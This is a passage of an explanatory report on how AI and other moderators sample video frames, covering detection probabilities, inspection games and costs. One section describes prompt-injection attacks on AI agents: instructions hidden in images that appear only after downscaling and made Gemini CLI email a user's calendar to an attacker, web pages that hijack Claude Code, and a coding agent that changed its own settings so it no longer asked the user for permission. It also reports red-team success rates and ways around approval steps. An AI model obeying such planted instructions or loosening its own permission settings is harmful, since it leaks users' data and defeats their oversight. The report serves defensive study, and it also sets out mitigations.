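In September 2017, Lee published a similar proposal for video-hosting sites, *Non-deterministic video frame sampling to thwart frame insertion attacks*. Lee's example is a site that allows only family-friendly videos and checks one frame per second. A prohibited video gets through if its uploader places acceptable frames at the moments of inspection. If the site randomises those moments, the uploader can't predict where to place the acceptable frames. The proposal appeared on Technical Disclosure Commons, a website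 where inventors publish ideas, so it is not evidence that any platform adopted the method.

### Text that appears when software shrinks an image

Shrinking a picture is also a kind of sampling, of pixels rather than frames. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but contain a readable instruction once a product shrinks them. The firm used these pictures to make commercial AI products act against their users.

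Software can shrink a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. The kept pixels are scattered through the original, where a person would hardly notice them, but they make up the whole of the small version. Most products blend neighbouring pixels instead, which can still give some pixels more weight than others. The underlying effect, called aliasing, also makes a finely striped shirt shimmer on television, because the camera samples the stripes too coarsely and records a pattern that isn't on the shirt.

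An attacker has to know how a product shrinks its images, since software libraries differ in their methods and even in their bugs. Companies don't usually publish this, but Trail of Bits could identify the method by sending test patterns and studying the distortions, much as Hosseini and colleagues had identified Google's sampling schedule. Keeping such details secret gives a company little protection if anyone can query the product.

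The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, a Google assistant that runs in a command-line window. The testers connected it to Zapier, a service that links applications, and kept the default configuration, which approved every tool call automatically. A user then uploaded an ordinary-looking picture. The assistant followed the instruction that appeared in the shrunken version, took data from the user's Google Calendar and emailed it to the attacker. The window offered no preview, so the user never saw the shrunken version that the model received.

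The method also worked on Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's workshop for developers) and Genspark, an assistant from another company. Vertex AI Studio did display the picture, but at full size, so a user who checked it would have been falsely reassured. Trail of Bits believes the weakness extends well beyond these products. It reports demonstrations but no success rates.

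Trail of Bits recommends that products avoid shrinking images and limit the size of uploads instead. This removes the cause, but users would have to resize large photographs, and the model would process more pixels. If a product must shrink images, the firm recommends showing users exactly what the model receives, even in command-line tools. A preview is easy to add but helps only if someone looks at it, and few people would inspect each of the hundreds of screenshots that an agent may take during a long task. The firm says that switching to a less vulnerable shrinking method is not a dependable fix, because the attack isn't limited to the common methods.

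Shrinking an image and enlarging it again nearly stopped the laboratory attack on GPT-5.5, so the same operation can destroy one hidden instruction and reveal another. But the firm mainly recommends requiring explicit confirmation before a sensitive action, which would have interrupted the calendar theft however the instruction had arrived.

### How often agents follow planted instructions

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by opening web pages, running code or operating a computer's mouse and keyboard. Developers now measure how often attackers can redirect their agents. Many of the available figures are for Claude because its developer, Anthropic, publishes them in detail. They don't mean that Claude is weaker than its competitors.

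Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of that older model by the security company Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. The measured 63 percent suggests that almost every attack fails on some tasks, while a few attempts are enough on others.

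Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, contains tests with 1 to 200 attempts. A system card is a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. These are the results for Fable 5.1, the publicly available version:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attacker | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
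| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1 | Fixed attacks | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Same benchmark | 15 | Fixed attacks | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | Automated, trained on these scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same scenarios | 200 | Stronger version, trained for longer | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
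| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | Automated, trained on these scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | 10 | Fixed attacks, developed against an older model | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% |

The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, in which people tried to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise systems or make unwanted payments. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked well across several models. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1 and 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Rates for most other models were between 24 and 53 percent. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection safeguards, whereas the other companies' public versions may have had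 some.

In the coding tests, the attacker was an automated system called Shade. Gray Swan trained it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones, so it had adapted to the tasks but not to Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers these conditions to favor the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

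The safeguards in these tests are probes that inspect what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters. But when that attacker could make 200 attempts unnoticed, at least one succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. The lower success rate is therefore valuable mainly to a company that can detect and block an attacker after a few failures.

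### Screenshots and text

Anthropic divides its results by the kind of work the agent does, not by whether the attack arrived as an image or as text. Computer use comes closest to a test of images, because computer-use agents generally work from screenshots. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1 percent in computer use, 0.3 percent in coding and zero in other tool use. The higher rate in computer use would fit a weakness in handling images.

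In the tests with Shade, by contrast, the attacker succeeded far more often in coding, where most material is text, than in computer use. Neither comparison shows whether images are more dangerous than text, because the scenarios and attacks also differed. The browser test could have allowed a better comparison, since some of its attacks appeared in screenshots and others in text that the agent read from the page, but Anthropic reports only the combined rate.

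Outside testers have mostly reported attacks through web pages. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run an attacker's code by asking it to summarise a page. The attack succeeded up to 80 percent of the time. This is the highest success rate rather than the average, so it can't be compared directly with the rates in the system card. Anthropic responded that the product was working as designed, so its disagreement with the researcher is mainly about whether the agent's behaviour is a flaw.

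Trail of Bits audited Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and found four injection techniques that could extract a user's private Gmail data. They included fake security mechanisms and text made to look like a request from the user. Like the firm's work on shrinking images, the audit identified weaknesses without measuring how often an attack would succeed.

### Moving targets

Even a careful test of a product may measure a different model from the one named on it. Anthropic runs a filter that looks for dangerous requests about hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none were among the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A filter meant to prevent one kind of misuse had therefore sent most of the requests to a model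 that was easier to redirect. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

The clean record on those 369 requests is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter may have blocked the attacks that would have been hardest for Fable 5.1 to resist. An outsider without Anthropic's records could have mistakenly attributed all the results to Fable 5.1.

The tests also change. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September system card, the rate for the same model is 4.8 percent. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and had begun to include answers from the older models, so the rise is not evidence that Opus 5 had become weaker.

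In February, VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts had all failed against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. By September, the stronger version of Shade succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios, with or without probes. In computer use, attacks succeeded less often against the newer model. Against Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded in two of 14 scenarios, or 14 percent. This is probably a real improvement, though the attacks may also have differed.

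Developers replace models and safeguards faster than outsiders can test them. Anthropic has already replaced the original safeguards in its Chrome extension. It released the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 on November 9, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 system card, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026) reports injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models in the comparison, so resistance to injection doesn't guarantee resistance to every kind of misuse.

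Most of the testers have a commercial interest in the results. Trail of Bits sells security audits and Gray Swan sells automated attack testing, so alarming results help advertise their services, while Anthropic benefits from reassuring ones. The findings may still be accurate, and Anthropic did publish the 57 percent rate along with more flattering figures. But a demonstration chosen for its effect is weak evidence of typical risk, and a company decides which tests of its own product to run and publish. Results are more useful when a report gives the number of attempts, the failures and the settings, because other testers can then try to repeat them.

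### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Probes and filters have to recognise an injection, but attackers can keep changing its form. Security researchers at NVIDIA got models to produce code from rows of pictures that contained no writing. In one example, a model treated pictures of a printer, a person waving and a globe as a puzzle and solved it by writing a program that prints "hello world". NVIDIA concludes that defenders should focus on what the model is about to do. It demonstrates the attacks but doesn't report how often they succeed.

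Other protections assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model. The simplest is to give an agent only the permissions it needs for the task. Anthropic observes that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. If an assistant can read a calendar but cannot send anything, a hidden instruction may still mislead it but cannot make it email the calendar to a stranger. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the theft required access to the calendar, a means of sending email and automatic approval. Removing any one of these would have stopped that attack.

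Restrictions on an agent offer little protection if they allow harmful actions or if a misled agent can change them. Trail of Bits describes earlier attacks on coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that worked without breaking the agents' restrictions. Some used harmful actions that the agent's restricted environment allowed, and others sent data through websites on an overly broad list of approved addresses. In a third group, the agent changed its own settings so that it no longer had to ask the user for permission.

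Tighter permissions limit what the assistant can do. One that can't send email can't invite people to the meeting it has just arranged, so the user has to send the invitations or grant permission for that task. Neither Trail of Bits nor NVIDIA measured how many ordinary jobs fail under tighter permissions. The number surely depends on the kind of job. An agent that handles someone's correspondence is nearly useless if it can't send messages, while one that summarises documents hardly needs to send anything.

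A more thorough design separates the component that reads untrusted material from the component that acts. In an agent that pays invoices, for example, one model reads the scanned invoice but has no tools, and can only fill in a form with the supplier, amount and account number. A second component receives only the form, and makes the payment if the supplier and account match the company's records. If the scan contains an instruction to email the customer list, the form has no field for it. An attacker can still put a false amount in the amount field, because the separation keeps text in the scan from changing which action the agent takes but doesn't check that the invoice is accurate.

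The evidence for how well this design would protect a commercial product is largely indirect. In one laboratory experiment, many attacks succeeded when the model received the original image along with a filtered transcript. In another, some misleading signs survived transcription. These failures suggest that the acting component must receive neither the image nor free text copied from it. Neither experiment tested a separation this strict, and Anthropic's published injection tests don't measure it on its own.

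Separation would also rule out some useful work. If a user asks an agent to assemble a spreadsheet according to the instructions in a colleague's email, the agent has to follow instructions in untrusted material, which the designer of a form with fixed fields can't anticipate. Separation also takes at least one extra processing step, and someone has to design the form for each kind of task. It therefore suits repetitive work such as processing invoices better than the varied tasks of a general assistant.

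Confirmation lets an agent keep its full abilities but makes it ask the user before a consequential action. Trail of Bits argues that text inside an image should never be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit consent. This safeguard depends on a working approval step and an attentive user. Trail of Bits has bypassed the human approval step in three agent platforms and run commands on them. If an agent asks about every file it opens, people will soon click "yes" without reading. Frequent requests also defeat the purpose of an agent that is supposed to work alone for hours.

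Anthropic's "auto mode", now the default in Claude Code, combines the probes on incoming material with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. In the browser test, auto mode reduced the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 2.64 percent to zero. Because Anthropic reports the two layers together, the result doesn't show how much the action classifier contributed. No attack succeeded in the 110 scenarios, but even if these were a random sample of such attacks, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be nearly 3 percent. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who had practised against auto mode might do better.

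Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for auto mode alongside these results, so readers can't tell how often it stops an action the user wanted. Anthropic does acknowledge that its filters against hacking block some harmless requests, and on Gray Swan's benchmark those filters switched about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to the older model.

NVIDIA also recommends limiting how often an agent can act and providing a way to undo its actions. These measures interrupt the user less than constant requests for approval. A limit would reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets, which strongly affected the results of Gray Swan's tests. A deleted file can be restored if there is a backup, but a calendar emailed to a stranger can't be taken back, so confirmation is most valuable before an agent sends data, pays money or does anything else that can't be undone.

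## The probability that a sample catches a short segment

Limiting an agent's permissions can contain the damage when a hidden instruction gets through. Harmful footage has no equivalent safeguard because the harm happens when someone watches it, so a moderator has to find it first. The chance of finding it depends on how many frames the moderator inspects, how they are spaced, and how well the moderator judges each one.

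A ten-minute video at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames. If a harmful segment lasts two seconds, it fills 60 of them, or one in 300. We assume for now that the moderator recognises the harm whenever it inspects any of those 60 frames.

### Evenly spaced frames and random frames

If the moderator inspects 60 evenly spaced frames, the sampling interval is ten seconds. It picks the first frame at random from the first ten seconds and then takes one every ten seconds. When the harmful segment begins, the next inspection is equally likely to come at any moment in the following ten seconds. It catches the segment only if it comes within two seconds, so the chance is 20 percent. For a segment of length d and a sampling interval D, the probability is

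min(1, d/D)

By this formula, the moderator needs 285 frames for a 95 percent chance of catching the segment. With 300 frames, one every two seconds, at least one frame is certain to fall inside it.

The random start matters only if someone is trying to evade the moderator. Most people who upload harmful footage don't know the schedule, so their segments fall at arbitrary points and a fixed start works just as well on average. But an uploader who knows the start, as anyone could with Google's 2017 service, can place a segment between sampled frames and reduce the probability of catching it to zero. Even sampling 299 frames would leave gaps slightly longer than two seconds.

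The moderator could instead choose every frame independently at random. If a share p of the frames is harmful, each choice misses with probability 1 − p, and k choices all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of inspecting at least one harmful frame is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1/300 and 60 frames, the probability is about 18 percent. Both methods inspect 0.2 harmful frames on average, but independent choices sometimes pick two frames from the same harmful segment, and the second doesn't help if one was enough to catch it. This overlap becomes more common as the sample grows, so a 95 percent chance of catching the segment takes 898 independent frames. The formula allows the moderator to pick the same frame twice. Hosseini and colleagues give a version without repeats, which lowers the number only to about 876.

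A compromise is to divide the video into equal time windows and inspect one random frame from each. With 60 windows of ten seconds, a two-second harmful segment that lies inside one window has a 20 percent chance of being caught. If it straddles two windows, the chance falls to 19 percent at worst.

| Schedule | Chance with 60 frames | Chance with 300 frames | Frames needed for 95% | Frames needed for certainty |
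|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing, random start | 20% | 100% | 285 | 300 |
| One random frame per window | 20% | 83% | about 400 | 600 |
| Independent random frames | 18% | 63% | 898 | nearly all 18,000 |

The figures for time windows are averages over all positions of the segment. At 300 frames, the chance of catching a segment split equally between two windows is 75 percent, because both random frames can fall outside it. Every two-second segment is certain to contain a whole window only when the windows are one second long.

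### Harm that repeats at regular intervals

Even spacing is the best of these schedules for catching a single segment. But if the 60 harmful frames are scattered singly, one every ten seconds, a moderator that inspects one frame every ten seconds sees either all of them or none, depending on the starting point. The probability that it sees them is 1 in 300, compared with 20 percent when they formed one segment. Independently chosen frames still have an 18 percent chance of including at least one harmful frame, and choosing one random frame per window gives the same chance.

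Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2002) recommends regular grids for finding a "hot spot" of contaminated soil, but warns against regular sampling of anything that may follow the same cycle. For example, if a plant cleans its ducts every Monday morning, nobody should sample the air nearby only on Monday mornings. The guidance also describes picking a random point in each grid cell, the equivalent of time windows, as a way to combine randomness with good coverage.

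Wolter (1983), in *An Investigation of Some Estimators of Variance for Systematic Sampling*, calls periodic populations the "nemesis" of sampling at fixed intervals. A formula in the paper explains why. If a sample of n items estimates an average, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance in the whole population and ρ measures how similar the items within one sample are. When ρ is zero, all n items count. In the periodic video, every frame in a sample gives the same result, so ρ is 1 and the 60 frames are worth only one.

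The choice therefore depends on the number of frames sampled. With 60 frames, time windows are safer because they lower the chance of catching a single segment by at most one percentage point and prevent the sharp drop in detection against a regular pattern. With 300 frames or more, even spacing guarantees at least one frame from any two-second segment, while time windows need twice as many frames to do the same. A moderator that wants both this guarantee and protection against regular patterns could use even spacing and add a few random frames.

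### Inspection as a game

An uploader who deliberately hides footage will react to the moderator's schedule. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone with a motive to break the rules is obeying them (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*). The theory grew out of arms control in the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*), and researchers have since applied it to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

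Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish inspection games from ordinary quality control, where faults occur by accident and nobody is trying to hide them. A moderator faces both situations. Someone may film a fight in the background without knowing it, but a person who inserts a prohibited clip into a cartoon may have timed it to evade sampling.

Suppose a moderator can inspect only one half of a video. If the moderator always inspects the first half, the uploader can put a harmful clip in the second, and if the moderator switches halves, the uploader will too. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) finds more generally that no fixed pair of choices is stable, because one side would always want to change. The usual solution is for both sides to randomise. If the moderator picks a half by tossing a coin, the clip has a 50 percent chance of being inspected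 wherever it is.

The same reasoning limits any schedule in the ten-minute example. The video contains 300 two-second slots, and 60 inspected frames can fall in at most 60 of them. If the uploader puts the clip in a slot chosen at random, no schedule has more than a 20 percent chance of catching it. Evenly spaced frames with a random start have a 20 percent chance wherever the clip is, so this is the best possible schedule against a single clip of this length.

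In *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter*, Lin (2019) proves a more general version for guards who pass a fence that takes an intruder a fixed time to get through. The guards correspond to inspected frames and the intrusion to the harmful segment. If the intruder can't see the guards, even spacing with a random start is optimal. Sending guards at independent random times does worse because some intruders meet several guards and others meet none.

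Evenly spaced checks fail if the intruder can see the guards, because the intruder can safely start just after one has passed. This hardly matters for an uploaded file, which the uploader has to finish before any inspection. It could matter for a live stream if the streamer could notice the checks. In Lin's solution for short intrusions, applied to the example, the moderator inspects a frame with a probability of 20 percent every two seconds. Each two-second segment then has a 20 percent chance of inspection, even if the streamer has seen every earlier check. The moderator still inspects 60 frames on average. Visible guards who randomise in this way do as well as hidden ones.

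This strategy is optimal for intrusions of a known length. When the length varies, Lin suggests planning for the shortest intrusion, since a longer one gives the guards more time. A moderator likewise has to choose the shortest segment that its sampling should catch, and accept that it may miss shorter ones.

Timing becomes more complicated when the inspector has a fixed number of checks and the other side can count them. The smallest case of von Stengel's game has two periods and one inspection. If the violator would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, then under the formula the inspector should use its check in the first period only a third of the time, because an early check leaves the second period unguarded. A platform that reviews one of an account's next two uploads in full would face the same problem if the account holder could tell when the review had happened.

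An inspector can also announce that it will randomise and commit to the probabilities. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership, and it can deter violations as well as detect them. With a 20 percent chance of detection, an attempt is unprofitable only if the penalty is more than four times the gain from success. At 95 percent, a penalty of about a nineteenth of the gain is enough. Announcing the probabilities doesn't help the uploader as long as the frames chosen for inspection stay secret. Deterrence is weak, however, if a banned user can open a new account in a minute.

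An uploader can also resubmit a rejected video. If each submission has an independent 95 percent chance of detection, the chance that at least one of 14 submissions gets through is slightly above 50 percent, unless the platform recognises files it has already rejected.

For a live stream, the time until detection may matter more than whether the moderator detects the harm. Avenhaus and Krieger devote much of their book to games in which the violator tries to maximise that time. If harmful footage continues indefinitely and the moderator inspects a frame every ten seconds, the first inspection comes an average of five seconds after the footage begins. If the inspections come at independent random times at the same overall rate, the average wait is about ten seconds. If the moderator recognises the harm at once and can cut the stream immediately, even spacing halves the average number of harmful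 frames a viewer sees.

### Imperfect recognition

Real moderators also miss harm in frames they inspect. Let r be the recall per frame, meaning the share of inspected harmful frames that the moderator flags. If it inspects m harmful frames and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^m

With a recall of 80 percent, one harmful frame in the sample gives an 80 percent chance of detection, two give 96 percent and three give more than 99 percent. In the ten-minute video, 300 evenly spaced frames are guaranteed to include one frame from the segment, so the chance of detection is 80 percent. Reaching 96 percent takes 600 frames, or one per second. With 60 frames, the chance of including a frame from the segment is only 20 percent, so the chance of detection is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent.

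When d/D isn't a whole number, the number of harmful frames in an evenly spaced sample varies by one. With 400 frames, the interval is 1.5 seconds and d/D is 1.33, so the sample contains one harmful frame two-thirds of the time and two the rest of the time. The chance of detection is the weighted average of 80 and 96 percent, or about 85 percent. Lin proves that for a given average number of looks, detection is most likely when that number varies as little as possible.

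Cao and colleagues simulated this kind of sampling by inserting a continuous segment at a random point in a 2,000-frame video. When the segment was a little over 8 percent of the video, it contained three of the 32 sampled frames slightly more than half the time. This is consistent with the expected result, since 8 percent of 32 is 2.56, which means three frames 56 percent of the time and two frames otherwise. A model that judges all 32 frames together may give little weight to only two or three of them.

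Sampling more frames doesn't help if r is zero. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clip. Some only evade sampling, and dense frame checking can catch them. In others the harm lies in the motion, and a per-frame checker may find nothing wrong with any single frame.

### How false alarms accumulate

A common rule is to flag a video if any of its inspected frames looks harmful. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of harmful teen videos on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, tested a similar rule. It classified each video at four sampling rates, from 0.3 to 1 frame per second, and flagged it if any of the four results was "harmful". This maximises recall, but each additional check can raise a false alarm.

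Suppose a per-frame checker wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless video after inspecting k frames is 1 − 0.999^k. This is about 6 percent for 60 frames, 26 percent for 300 and 45 percent for 600. If the checker inspected all 18,000 frames, it would flag practically every video. To flag only 1 percent of harmless videos when inspecting 600 frames, it could wrongly flag only about one frame in 60,000.

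The moderator could require two flagged frames instead of one. With 600 independent frames, this reduces the false alarm rate for harmless videos from 45 to 12 percent. But in the ten-minute example, only two of the 600 frames are harmful, and the moderator must recognise both. With a recall of 80 percent per frame, detection falls from 96 to 64 percent. The rule works much better for long harmful scenes than for short ones.

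### Why neighbouring frames are not independent

These calculations treat each frame as an independent test, but consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical. If smoke hides a weapon in one frame, it probably hides it a thirtieth of a second later too. A checker that mistakes a red scarf for blood is likely to keep making the mistake until the camera moves. Search theorists have the same problem with repeated passes over one area. *Modeling sequential searches with ancillary target dependencies* (Wettergren and Baylog, 2010) models cases where the chance of finding a target differs from what it would be if the scans were independent.

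Extra frames usually improve detection less than the formula suggests. With two harmful frames and a recall of 80 percent, the chance of detection is 96 percent if the errors are independent and 88 percent if they have a correlation of 0.5. If the checker always makes the same decision on both frames, the chance stays at 80 percent.

Wolter's formula implies that if every pair of frames in the two-second segment had a correlation of 0.5, all 60 frames together would give about as much information as two independent ones. This is only a rough guide to the limit, because the formula concerns averages rather than the chance of at least one detection. The formula still suggests spreading the inspected frames out, since frames further apart are more likely to show a different angle or a clearer view. Even spacing does this automatically, whereas independent random choices can put two frames side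 by side.

Correlation between frames also reduces the share of harmless videos that are wrongly flagged. Suppose the 600 inspected frames come from 30 scenes with 20 frames each, and the checker gives the same verdict on every frame in a scene. A harmless video then has 30 chances of a false alarm instead of 600, so its false alarm rate is about 3 percent rather than 45 percent. The average number of wrongly flagged frames per video is still 0.6, but they fall in fewer videos. Requiring two flagged frames would no longer help, because a checker that wrongly flags one frame in a scene also flags the other 19.

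Real videos fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on the footage. Frames from a fixed security camera are highly correlated, while frames from a music video with a cut every second are much less so. An operator therefore has to measure error rates on whole videos rather than calculate them from the rates for single frames.

### When harmful videos are rare

When harmful videos are rare, most of the videos a moderator flags can be harmless, even if its false alarm rate per video is low. Suppose one video in 1,000 is harmful, and a moderator detects 95 percent of harmful videos and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 videos, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged videos, or about 9 percent, are harmful.

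Even if the moderator caught all 100 harmful videos, the share of flagged videos that are harmful would still be about 9 percent. If it instead kept its current detection rate and cut its false alarm rate to 0.1 percent, almost half of the flagged videos would be harmful. Human reviewers who see ten harmless videos for every harmful one may start to approve videos too quickly.

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* reports a classifier with a recall of 97.95 percent and a false alarm rate of 4.30 percent in one evaluation. If one in ten of the videos it checks is harmful, as might be the case for videos that users have reported, about 72 percent of its flags would be correct. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, about 2 percent would be. The classifier could therefore work well on reported videos but give reviewers too many false alarms to handle if a platform ran it on every upload.

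### Necessary sampling density

The number of frames a moderator needs depends on what they are looking for. *Does Your Vision-Language Model Get Lost in the Long Video Sampling Dilemma?* (Qu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines the necessary sampling density of a question as the lowest rate of uniform sampling that gives enough information to answer it, assuming no prior knowledge of the video. The paper gives the example of an hour of footage from a camera worn on a shopping trip. One frame per minute, or 60 frames, is often enough to tell which places the person visited. Determining the order in which they bagged their groceries takes about one frame per second, or 3,600 frames, because each action lasts about a second.

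The sampling rate needed for moderation is the number of harmful frames the moderator must inspect divided by the length of the segment. If one frame is enough, a two-second segment requires one frame every two seconds. If recall is 80 percent per frame, errors are independent and the target is 95 percent detection, the moderator must inspect two frames, which requires one frame per second, Gemini's default rate. At that rate, a half-second segment has only a 50 percent chance of being sampled.

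A cap on the number of sampled frames weakens screening as videos get longer, because the frames are farther apart. Sixty evenly spaced frames are certain to catch a two-second segment in a one-minute video. The chance falls to 20 percent in a ten-minute video and about 3 percent in an hour-long one.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether models can use a dense sample. Their benchmark has 1,304 multiple-choice questions about short sequences of actions in 400 videos that average 45 minutes. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 56.2 percent correctly when it received the whole video at one frame per second, or about 2,700 frames. It answered 64.8 percent correctly when it received only the relevant few minutes at the same rate, or about 180 frames. The relevant frames were equally dense in both cases, so the irrelevant ones apparently made the task harder. The model answered 29.1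 percent correctly without any frames, so some of its correct answers in the other tests were probably guesses.

The team's remedy is to sample the whole video sparsely, use the model to identify the relevant part, and then sample that part densely. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL answered 52.2 percent of questions correctly from about 225 frames, compared with 52.5 percent from 768 evenly spaced frames. As with prompt-guided sampling, the gain may not carry over to screening, because each question in the benchmark describes the part of the video it concerns, and that part usually lasts several minutes. The first pass uses four frames per minute, so it has only a 13 percent chance of including a frame from a two-second harmful segment. If it misses the segment and the surrounding footage contains no sign of the harm, nothing directs the second pass there.

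## What full analysis costs and how large platforms avoid paying it

A moderator that checked every frame could miss harmful footage only by misjudging it. Google's published token counts and prices for its Gemini models make it possible to estimate what this would cost. Engineers at TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, have described how they screen video for much less.

### The price of an hour

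Gemini reads one frame per second by default. For the current models, Google's *Media resolution* gives about 70 tokens per frame at low resolution, which is the default for video, and 280 at high resolution. Sound adds 25 tokens per second. At f frames per second and t tokens per frame, the number of tokens in an hour of video is about

3,600 × (f × t + 25)

With the default settings, that is 342,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, costs $0.75 per million input tokens. The price doubles on January 1, 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

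| What the model reads | Tokens per hour of video | Cost in December 2026 | Cost from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame per second, low resolution (default) | 342,000 | $0.26 | $0.51 |
| 1 frame per second, high resolution | 1,098,000 | $0.82 | $1.65 |
| All 30 frames per second, low resolution (hypothetical) | 7,650,000 | $5.74 | $11.48 |
| All 30 frames per second, high resolution (hypothetical) | 30,330,000 | $22.75 | $45.50 |

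The last two rows are hypothetical because an hour at 30 frames per second is far too long for a single request. Google's separate guide to video gives slightly different counts (66 or 258 tokens per frame and 32 per second of sound). At those rates, an hour costs about $0.26 at the default. Analyzing every frame costs about $5.43 at low resolution and $21 at high resolution.

Actual token use is a little higher than the formula's estimate. GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash* reports that a 30-minute news broadcast used 191,478 tokens at low resolution and 559,560 at high, or 106 and 311 tokens per second. The formula gives 95 and 305. The extra tokens are probably metadata, such as the timestamp that Google adds every second.

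The table also leaves out the cost of the model's output, which is $3.75 per million tokens, including any reasoning before the answer. This hardly matters for an hour of video. But a 30-second clip takes only about 2,850 input tokens, which cost about a fifth of a cent, so 500 tokens of reasoning and answer would nearly double the total cost.

The choice of model affects the cost as much as the resolution does. Google charges half price for batch requests, which don't need an immediate answer. Processing an hour of video at the default resolution would cost about five cents with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in batch mode, compared with $1.03 with Gemini 4 Neon at its standard price.

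Most of the extra money spent on reading every frame goes towards catching very short segments. Sampling one frame per second captures at least one frame of any segment that lasts a second or more. Two frames per second do the same for half-second segments and cost $0.45 an hour, and ten per second do it for tenth-of-a-second segments at $1.96 an hour. Reading all 30 frames per second is necessary only to catch harm confined to a single frame.

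### The price of a platform

YouTube says people upload more than 20 million videos a day, but it doesn't give their length. Its best-known figure for length is 500 hours uploaded every minute, or 720,000 hours a day, which Tubefilter's *More Than 500 Hours Of Content Are Now Being Uploaded To YouTube* (2019) took from the company's press events. Elite Content Marketer's *YouTube statistics* says YouTube last repeated this figure in February 2023.

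Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) reports an estimate by the analysis firm Omdia that YouTube's whole collection runs to 280,000 years. The average video would then last just under five minutes, so a rough updated figure for 20 million uploads a day is 1.6 million hours. The true figure may be lower, because many new uploads are short clips.

| What the model reads | Yearly cost at 720,000 hours a day | Yearly cost at 1.6 million hours a day |
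|---|---|---|
| 1 frame per second, low resolution | $67 million | $150 million |
| 1 frame per second, high resolution | $216 million | $481 million |
| Every frame, low resolution (hypothetical) | $1.5 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Every frame, high resolution (hypothetical) | $6.0 billion | $13.3 billion |

The table applies December 2026 list prices to a whole year. Google owns both YouTube and Gemini, so its cost is presumably lower. Even at list prices, the largest platforms seem able to afford to run a cheap multimodal model over every upload once, at one frame per second. Reading every frame costs 22 times as much at low resolution. A smaller company without its own models would pay close to the list price for either option.

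### Context, detail and delay

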